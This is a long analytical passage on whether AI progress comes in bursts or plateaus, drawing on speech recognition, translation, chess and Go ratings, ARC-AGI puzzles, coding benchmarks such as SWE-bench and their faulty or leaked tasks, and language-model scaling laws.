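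The passages were included because systems failed on them, so these rates don't measure performance on ordinary texts. They do show that the systems still make serious errors that other measures miss. Comet QE, an automatic quality score, rated Google Translate higher than the human translations on these passages, 69.8 to 60.4. When Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. The models could usually produce the right translation once the difficulty was pointed out, but they rarely identified it on their own.

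### How the two fields compare

Speech recognition stalled for about a decade before its burst of progress. Machine translation shows no similar stall on Edinburgh's test, where scores were still rising slowly when neural networks arrived. But three years of results from one university can't rule out an earlier stall.

The size of the burst in speech recognition depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. Between 2011 and 2014 the error rate fell from 16.1 to 10.4 percent. That 5.7-point drop put the field about 17 years ahead of the slow trend since 2000, but less than half a year ahead of the average trend since 1995. AI Impacts would call a 17-year jump substantial if the drop counted as a single step. From 2011 to 2017 the error rate halved about every three and a half years, only slightly faster than in the late 1990s. The burst was therefore mostly a return to an earlier pace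 after a long slowdown.

Both fields fit a succession of S-curves better than a single smooth trend. In speech recognition, the new method started roughly level with the old one and pulled ahead over five years. Translation changed methods faster, but the gain in BLEU was smaller. Neural systems went from one entry to dominance in two competitions and overtook their predecessors within about a year, so anyone who watched only the winning scores had little warning of the change.

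The later flattening came mainly from flaws in the tests. Switchboard's transcripts contained errors, and translations were judged against imperfect references and by raters who missed mistakes. These flaws don't explain the results for Icelandic or for the accents that recognizers handled badly in 2020, where the systems were still well behind people.

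## Did game-playing programs improve in jumps?

Much of the flattening in image recognition, speech and translation came from faulty test data or from scores that can't exceed 100 percent. Games largely avoid both problems, because the rules settle who won and a program that beats every existing opponent can still lose to its successor. If bursts and plateaus came only from flaws in tests, we should not see them in the records of chess and Go.

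### How an Elo rating works

An Elo rating predicts results between two players from the difference in their ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76 percent. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. If the largest possible adjustment is 20 points, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains about 15, and the loser drops by the same amount.

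A 200-point lead in Elo rating means an expected score of 76 percent, whether the players are rated 1,000 and 1,200 or 3,000 and 3,200. The formula sets no highest rating, so each new program that scores 76 percent against the current champion can be rated 200 points above it.

Perfect play still limits how high ratings can go, and draws can lower that limit. If a chess program draws 95 of 100 games against a perfect player and loses the other five, the perfect player scores 52.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 Elo points. Friedel argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no chess player or program will ever get much beyond 4,000. Draws affect Go ratings less, because White usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which makes a tied score impossible.

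### Four decades of chess ratings

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rated chess programs by playing them against one another. These are some of its year-end leaders:

| Year | Program | Rating | Average yearly gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 85 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 34 |
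| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 60 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 40 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 64 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 1 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 47 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 4 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest came in 2008. With the average gain of 57 points a year up to 2007, its size is:

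(3238 − 2935) ÷ 57 − 1 ≈ 4 years

Part of that jump came from new hardware. In 2008 the SSDF moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But Deep Rybka 3 also produced large jumps on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware.

The SSDF record then barely changed for five years. Extending the old trend from 2007 gives a rating of about 3,275 for 2013, only 34 points above the actual record, so the burst and the plateau nearly canceled out. This plateau was stagnation, because the record later rose by more than 300 points. The flat stretch after 2020 is harder to interpret. Draws may have compressed the ratings, or there may have been few new entrants, since the same version of Leela Chess Zero led the list in both 2022 and 2023.

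### Hardware and software in chess

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives a rough estimate that chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, with better hardware accounting for roughly half of the gain. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Searching one level deeper in the same time requires a computer about six times as fast.

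Chess programmers used a rule of thumb that doubling processor speed added 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would have supplied 30 of the 50 points gained each year. On equal hardware, which isolates the effect of software, the leading program of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006, a gain of 37 points a year. The two estimates add up to 67 points a year, more than the total gain of 50, which gives an idea of the error in each.

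Fast hardware can also exist before software that makes good use of it. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts this "hardware overhang" at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. An overhang makes a sudden jump possible, since a much better program could use the spare capacity at once. No such jump happened in chess, because the software improved in many small steps.

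### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player may place at the start. One stone corresponds to about one amateur rank. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In one series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during a separate three-year period.

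AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search through possible moves. One network proposed promising moves, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that people had expected this to take at least another decade.

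*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* compared AlphaGo with the strongest earlier programs and equated 230 Elo points with about one amateur rank. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated AlphaGo's successors on a matching scale.

| Program | Date | Elo | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1929 | – |
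| AlphaGo, one machine | October 2015 | 2890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | October 2015 | 3140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3739 | 7.9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 12.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 14.2 |

At the old rate of one rank a year, the version that beat Fan Hui was a jump of four to five years' progress, about the same as the jump in chess. By January 2017, programs had gained in about two years what would have taken almost 13 at that rate. The 13-year figure may be too high, because an amateur rank may not be worth 230 points at the professional level and games between related programs can exaggerate differences. Even half that gain would be more than six years' progress.

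AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, five months after the Fan Hui match. Its rating was close to that of the best human player, Ke Jie, which the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put at about 3,700. AlphaGo Master then won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

### Was it only more hardware and effort?

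A skeptical reading is that AlphaGo was well ahead of trend mainly because Google spent far more than anyone before it. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, while the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. Training one of its networks took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. AlphaGo's strength also varied greatly with the hardware it played on:

| Graphics processors | Elo |
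|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 |
| 2 | 2738 |
| 8 | 2890 |
| 176 | 3140 |
| 280 | 3168 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points, and about a fifth of that lead, 250 points, came from using many machines instead of one. With just two graphics processors, AlphaGo already led by more than 800 points. Its result with one processor seems to support the skeptics, since it was then only about one rank stronger than Crazy Stone, but a second processor added 557 points and the next six added only 152.

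AlphaGo's neural networks mattered more than its hardware. When Silver and colleagues removed both networks from the one-machine version, its rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, below Crazy Stone's. Later gains did not depend on more hardware during play either. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialized chips and beat AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, by 100 games to 0. Combining the two networks into one and adopting a newer network design each raised the rating by about 600 points.

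The skeptical reading is strongest for training. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games against itself over 40 days, which few other groups could have afforded. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, or roughly tenfold a year. But smaller teams were also improving quickly with neural networks. A program from one or two researchers at Facebook gained two to three ranks within months, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016. Go programs would probably have improved in a burst without DeepMind, but a smaller or later one.

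Ratings from a public server for Go programs also show a burst. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress from 2006, when programs began judging positions by playing out many random games, to 2012, and a big jump on the full board in 2016. But the server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show how much of the rise came in those years. On a small nine-by-nine board, deep learning brought little improvement, possibly because programs were already closer to perfect play.

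Forecasts that extrapolated the trend were more accurate than the prediction of another decade. In 2011 Yamashita extended the line through past ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one or two years too early. But progress slowed after that forecast, so the same method applied in early 2015 would have given a later date.

### How long did programs take to pass people?

Programs crossed the full range of human ability slowly in every game for which AI Impacts collected dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from a program with a beginner's rating of about 800 to the first program rated higher than any person. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, does the same for Go. The other estimates are from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*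 (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), the latter about a video game of fast-moving battles.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 (high professional) | about 21 |

The starting dates are uncertain because AI Impacts could not find the original source for the 1957 chess rating, and early Go programs rarely played in rated tournaments. The end date also depends on the milestone chosen. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nine years before the SSDF's leading program was rated higher than any human player.

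Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to champion level, but only five months of that passed between the first win over a professional and the defeat of Lee Sedol. The last step was short because professionals occupy a narrow band at the top of the human range. People who began watching when programs first challenged professionals saw a sudden leap, although programs had been climbing through the amateur ranks for decades.

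Progress also continued past the human level. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that Stockfish now has a rating of about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the peak of the top human player, Magnus Carlsen. Draughts, however, has a known end point, because a program achieved perfect play in 2007.

### Atari scores and a forecast that came true

Researchers score programs that play Atari video games on a scale where random play is 0 percent and a professional game tester's score is 100 percent. They train a separate copy of the system on each of about 50 games and report the median score, so a huge score in one game doesn't distort the result.

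*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) puts the best median score in 2016 at about 150 percent. Brundage had extended the trend by eye and predicted 300 to 500 percent for the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X reached 434 percent, but it used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. The best result with comparable resources was 223 percent, so the forecast was right about the record but too optimistic about progress for a given amount of computing power.

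These percentages can exaggerate changes in skill. In some games, a player who stops losing lives can keep collecting points until time runs out, so a small improvement multiplies the score. The median can also hide a lack of progress on the hardest games. Brundage gave a 70 percent chance that a system would exceed human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and later judged that none had.

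### Smooth scaling in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones tested how playing strength depends on computing power when the method stays the same. Jones used a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's to train many programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from three to nine cells across.

For each board size, the best Elo rating stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and leveled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times as much computation added about 500 points, and a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, which required more computation to reach the same standard.

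Hex therefore shows a slow start, a rise and a plateau even on the Elo scale, but here the plateau occurs because the programs have mastered the game. The straight section is evidence of smooth growth only for a fixed method. Performance can rise smoothly with computing power and still jump over time. If researchers suddenly use a hundred times as much computing power for training, the same line implies a jump of 1,000 Elo points.

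### Puzzles that models solved within months

The ARC-AGI tests are a recent example of a scale with a maximum score. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to results from the organization ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

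Part of the steepness comes from the percentage scale. The Elo formula can remove this effect if each puzzle counts as an opponent of equal strength. The rise from 3 to 95.8 percent then equals about 1,150 Elo points in 18 months, close to AlphaGo's initial lead over Crazy Stone. Chess programs would have taken more than 20 years to gain that much at their long-run rate. The comparison between fields is loose, but it makes the percentage scale unlikely to be the only cause of the burst. The arrival of reasoning models can't fully explain the rise either, because o3 was already a reasoning model.

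ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the games when the test appeared in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1 percent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

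A setup is the software that connects a model to the game, for example by showing it the screen and passing on its moves. The standard setup is the same for all developers' models, so its scores can be used to compare them. An adapted setup better shows what a model can do with suitable support. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so Astra's perfect score doesn't show that Astra was the better player under equal conditions.

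Astra's two results differ by 30 points, so mixing the setups in one frontier curve would make gains from the surrounding software look like gains in the model. But even on the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months. There are too few published points to tell whether ability grew steadily during those months or in one or two jumps.

### Bursts on a scale without a fixed top

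Chess and Go use the same rating formula, yet chess ratings rose fairly evenly for decades while Go ratings shot up after 2015. A percentage ceiling can't explain that difference or the five flat years in chess after 2008. Bursts and stagnation can therefore both occur without saturation, although equal Elo gains may still not be equal gains in understanding.

The Go burst was also less abrupt than its total size suggests. The three versions after the first AlphaGo added 2.6, 4.9 and 1.4 ranks, at intervals of five to ten months. Measured against the old rate of one rank a year, none of the four steps was a discontinuity of more than about five years. AI Impacts would call none of them substantial, even though together they raised the record by 14 ranks in about two years. Someone tracking the rate of improvement could have noticed the burst by March 2016, even though it included no single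 enormous jump.

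## Is progress in writing code saturating?

As in chess and Go, a computer can check results in coding without human labels or ratings, by running the program to see whether it works. But most coding benchmarks report a percentage, so scores cannot exceed 100%, and the checks can be wrong. Since 2021, models' scores have risen on one benchmark after another, most of them harder than the one before.

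### Short functions and programming contests

OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming exercises, in July 2021. Each exercise describes a function, such as one that checks whether every number in a list is below a given limit, and the model has to write that function. An answer counts as correct if the function gives the right output in every test. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8 percent of the exercises on the first attempt. GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent in March 2023, and GPT-4o solved 90.2 percent in May 2024, 34 months after the first result.

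Akhtar and colleagues use HumanEval as an example of a saturated benchmark. It has so few exercises that chance alone could produce a gap of more than six points between two equally good models that score around 90 percent. Its checks also accepted some programs that didn't work, which is partly why models reached the top. When Jiawei Liu and colleagues wrote about 80 times as many checks in 2023, the score of one version of GPT-4 fell from 88 to 76 percent.

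Programming contests are harder. On the website Codeforces, people solve algorithm puzzles against the clock and earn ratings similar to Elo. DeepMind estimated a rating of 1,238 for its AlphaCode system in February 2022. An OpenAI system reached 1,807 in September 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 2,727 that December, above all but a fraction of a percent of human contestants. The record had been rising by about 219 points a year, so by AI Impacts' measure the size of the last step is:

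(2,727 − 1,807) ÷ 219 − 0.3 ≈ 4 years

The jump in Codeforces ratings is about as large as the jumps in chess in 2008 and Go in 2015. Its size is a rough estimate because the developers estimated the ratings themselves and used very different amounts of computing power. But Codeforces ratings have no fixed maximum, so the jump can't be an artifact of a percentage scale.

A single contest has a maximum score. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team.

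### Bug reports from real projects

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests this with bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. A task counts as solved if the new code passes hidden tests that check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 2 percent of the tasks.

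Some of those tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, appeared in August 2024, when the best score was 33.2 percent. By April 2025 the record was about 64 percent, and by August about 75 percent. Aaron Staley pointed out in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that this was below the 85 percent that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had forecast for the end of that month. Over the next six months the record rose by only six points, to 80.9 percent.

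### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details not in the bug report. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the bug report describes one problem but the tests cover three.

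That amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, three points above the record. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95 percent. OpenAI's figure is probably more accurate, because it comes from a detailed review and leaves out any faults in the tasks that o3 did not find hard.

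Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested what three leading models, including one of its own, had memorized by having GPT-5 prompt them for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of the original reports or fixes for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

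GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. OpenAI did not estimate how much of any model's score came from memory, but small gains near the top had become hard to interpret.

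OpenAI had some reason to look for faults in the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. The evidence is still convincing, because OpenAI published examples of the faulty tests and the reproduced fixes, including fixes that its own model had memorized.

### The harder successors

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. SWE-bench Pro appeared in September 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 56.8 percent by February 2026, so part of the rise came while the record on SWE-bench Verified was hardly moving. Models were therefore still getting better at fixing code, and scores on SWE-bench Verified had leveled off mostly because that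 benchmark was saturated.

The replacement had the same problems. OpenAI found 200 broken tasks through an automated review in which a researcher made the final judgment, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The highest score a model can reach on SWE-bench Pro is unknown. Engineers judged 30 percent of its tasks broken, yet the best model scored 80 percent. It passed 587 tasks, while the engineers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 broken tasks, the engineers most often chose tests that check too little as the main fault. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what those tests required or seen the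 answers in training.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. Models type commands into a text-only interface to complete jobs such as building old software, repairing a server or training a small model. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025, when the best systems completed about half of its 89 tasks. Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 77.3 percent.

### Is each new test another S-curve?

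The benchmark scores cover different parts of the percentage scale, so the table gives the rate of progress in log odds, the unit of capability in the earlier logistic example.

| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Months | Gain in log odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% | 90.2% | 34 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 80.9% | 15 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 3.9 |
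| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 50% | 77.3% | 3 | 4.9 |

Only on the two newest benchmarks did scores clearly rise faster than on earlier ones. The table also shows faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than on HumanEval, but that order depends on whether a March 2023 result from Reflexion counts. Reflexion, which let GPT-4 check and revise its own answers, scored 91 percent on HumanEval. If that result counts, HumanEval took 20 months and its rate was 1.9, slightly faster than SWE-bench Verified.

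These scores could have risen faster for reasons other than ability. Developers now train models specifically on such tasks and use better software to connect the model to the code, and some answers may have leaked. The newer tests may also separate recent models more finely. In August 2025, before either benchmark appeared, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on longer software tasks was somewhat faster than in earlier years, but without any very large jumps.

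The sequence of tests is weak evidence for the S-curve account of progress, even though it looks like a chain of S-curves. Each new curve starts low because designers pick tasks that existing models fail, whether or not a better method has arrived. The same models then appear near the top of one curve and in the middle of the next. A single ability that grew steadily would produce the same pattern, as long as researchers kept writing harder tests.

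Contest programming fits the S-curve account better. Scores rose rapidly in late 2024, and the rise came with a new method, training reasoning models. The scores were also measured on a scale that has no maximum.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Code that passes the tests can still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 fixes that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had adopted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its fixes accepted would score 50 percent.

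Even with that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automatic tests did. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

As models improved, their failures changed in a way that a single pass rate doesn't measure. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more fixes accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected fixes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

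The maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, in an analysis limited to models that held the record at release. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

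METR found less evidence than OpenAI that the automatic tests reject correct work. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed AI fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a fix for only one of the tasks. OpenAI found that more than half of the hard tasks it examined had tests that could reject correct work. The results probably differ because most of the failed fixes METR looked at were wrong, while OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

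METR has also tried tasks that no automatic test can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's task collection with longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where the work required judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train models on code by trial and error because a computer can score each attempt, but a choice of research direction is much harder to score.

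Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies release software only moderately faster than before.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, handle a company's real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in March agents working without human help completed 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

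In log odds, these gains are 1.8 and 2.2 a year, close to the rate on SWE-bench Verified. Progress on real work therefore shows no plateau either, though scores are much lower than on the benchmarks. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the gains may come from people choosing tasks better.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. Agents completed many other tasks with some help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

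Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but that people remain involved.

### Naam's critique of the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict popular forecasts. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside the two companies with the length that benchmarks imply. The benchmark figures are estimates made by converting a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon, at 80 percent success instead of the usual 50.

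| Benchmark-based estimate or forecast | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best models, September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate for the best models is 26.7 hours, so the internal figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks a machine can score, while real work is messier. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest test of this explanation because they compare the same models on both sides.

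Naam's essay lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is indeed an extrapolation, and direct measurements are too imprecise to check it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's software tasks were nearly saturated by March. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, at 50 percent success, had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

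Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so the objection remains open. Such a lead could affect the ratio for the best models, but not the ratios for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't work. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks.

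The two sides may also measure task length differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. In 2025 METR found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, this difference alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The benchmarks would still overstate what agents can do at work, but by much less than Naam's figures suggest.

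Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal figure is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. Whether this holds depends on the required success rate. One can make a rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks by treating them as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and assuming that each doubling in length lowers the log odds of success by the same amount.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
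|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80 percent is close to the 12 minutes that follow from Naam's ratios. At that success rate, the length of the tasks agents can do hardly grew in seven months. At 50 percent, it doubled about every five months, faster than the seven-month doubling METR found for the years since 2019. All four lengths lie outside the range of the data or near its edge, so they could be quite inaccurate. But they suggest that agents are quickly learning to do longer tasks some of the time, while their reliability on short ones improves slowly.

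## Do scaling laws make progress smooth and predictable?

Most forecasts of coding ability extend a trend through time. Scaling laws, the main evidence for the smooth-growth account, instead let developers estimate how good a model will be before they train it. These laws fit the error of a single training method very well, but warning time depends on which tasks models can do in a given year.

### The basic formula

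The simplest scaling law for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, is:

L = E + A ÷ C^α

L is the loss, and C is the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The rest, A ÷ C^α, is the reducible error. It shrinks as C grows, at a rate set by the exponent α, and A sets its overall scale.

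Suppose E is 1.9, α is 0.1 and a small model has a reducible error of 2. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79.

| Computing power | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 2.70 |

Each tenfold increase removes 21 percent of the remaining reducible error, and a thousandfold increase halves it. The reducible error falls in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The total loss levels off toward 1.9, and successive drops in the table shrink from 0.41 to 0.21. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the slope can differ from one range to another, so a scaling law is a summary of measurements, not a theorem.

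### From four fields to language models

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the first broad test, published as *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They varied the amount of training data and increased the size of the models along with it, which took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields they tried, error fell as a power law in the amount of data.

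| Field | Error measure | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Language (predicting words) | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Image recognition | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |

These slopes depend on how error is measured. When the same image networks were allowed five guesses per photograph, ten times the data cut their error by 67 percent instead of 51 percent.

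The curves were also flat at both ends. Image networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category did no better than guessing. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving up to about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues expected even the largest models to level off eventually, at an error that no amount of data could remove. Their scaling laws therefore describe the middle of a curve that has a slow start and a plateau.

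Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added computing power to the list of inputs. They studied Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the computing power lowered the loss by about 11 percent. Their formula has no constant term E, though they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. Changing the network's shape, even varying its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, had little effect on the loss.

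Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models and separated the effects of size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the error from limited training. A developer with a fixed budget has to balance the two, because a larger model leaves less computing power for data.

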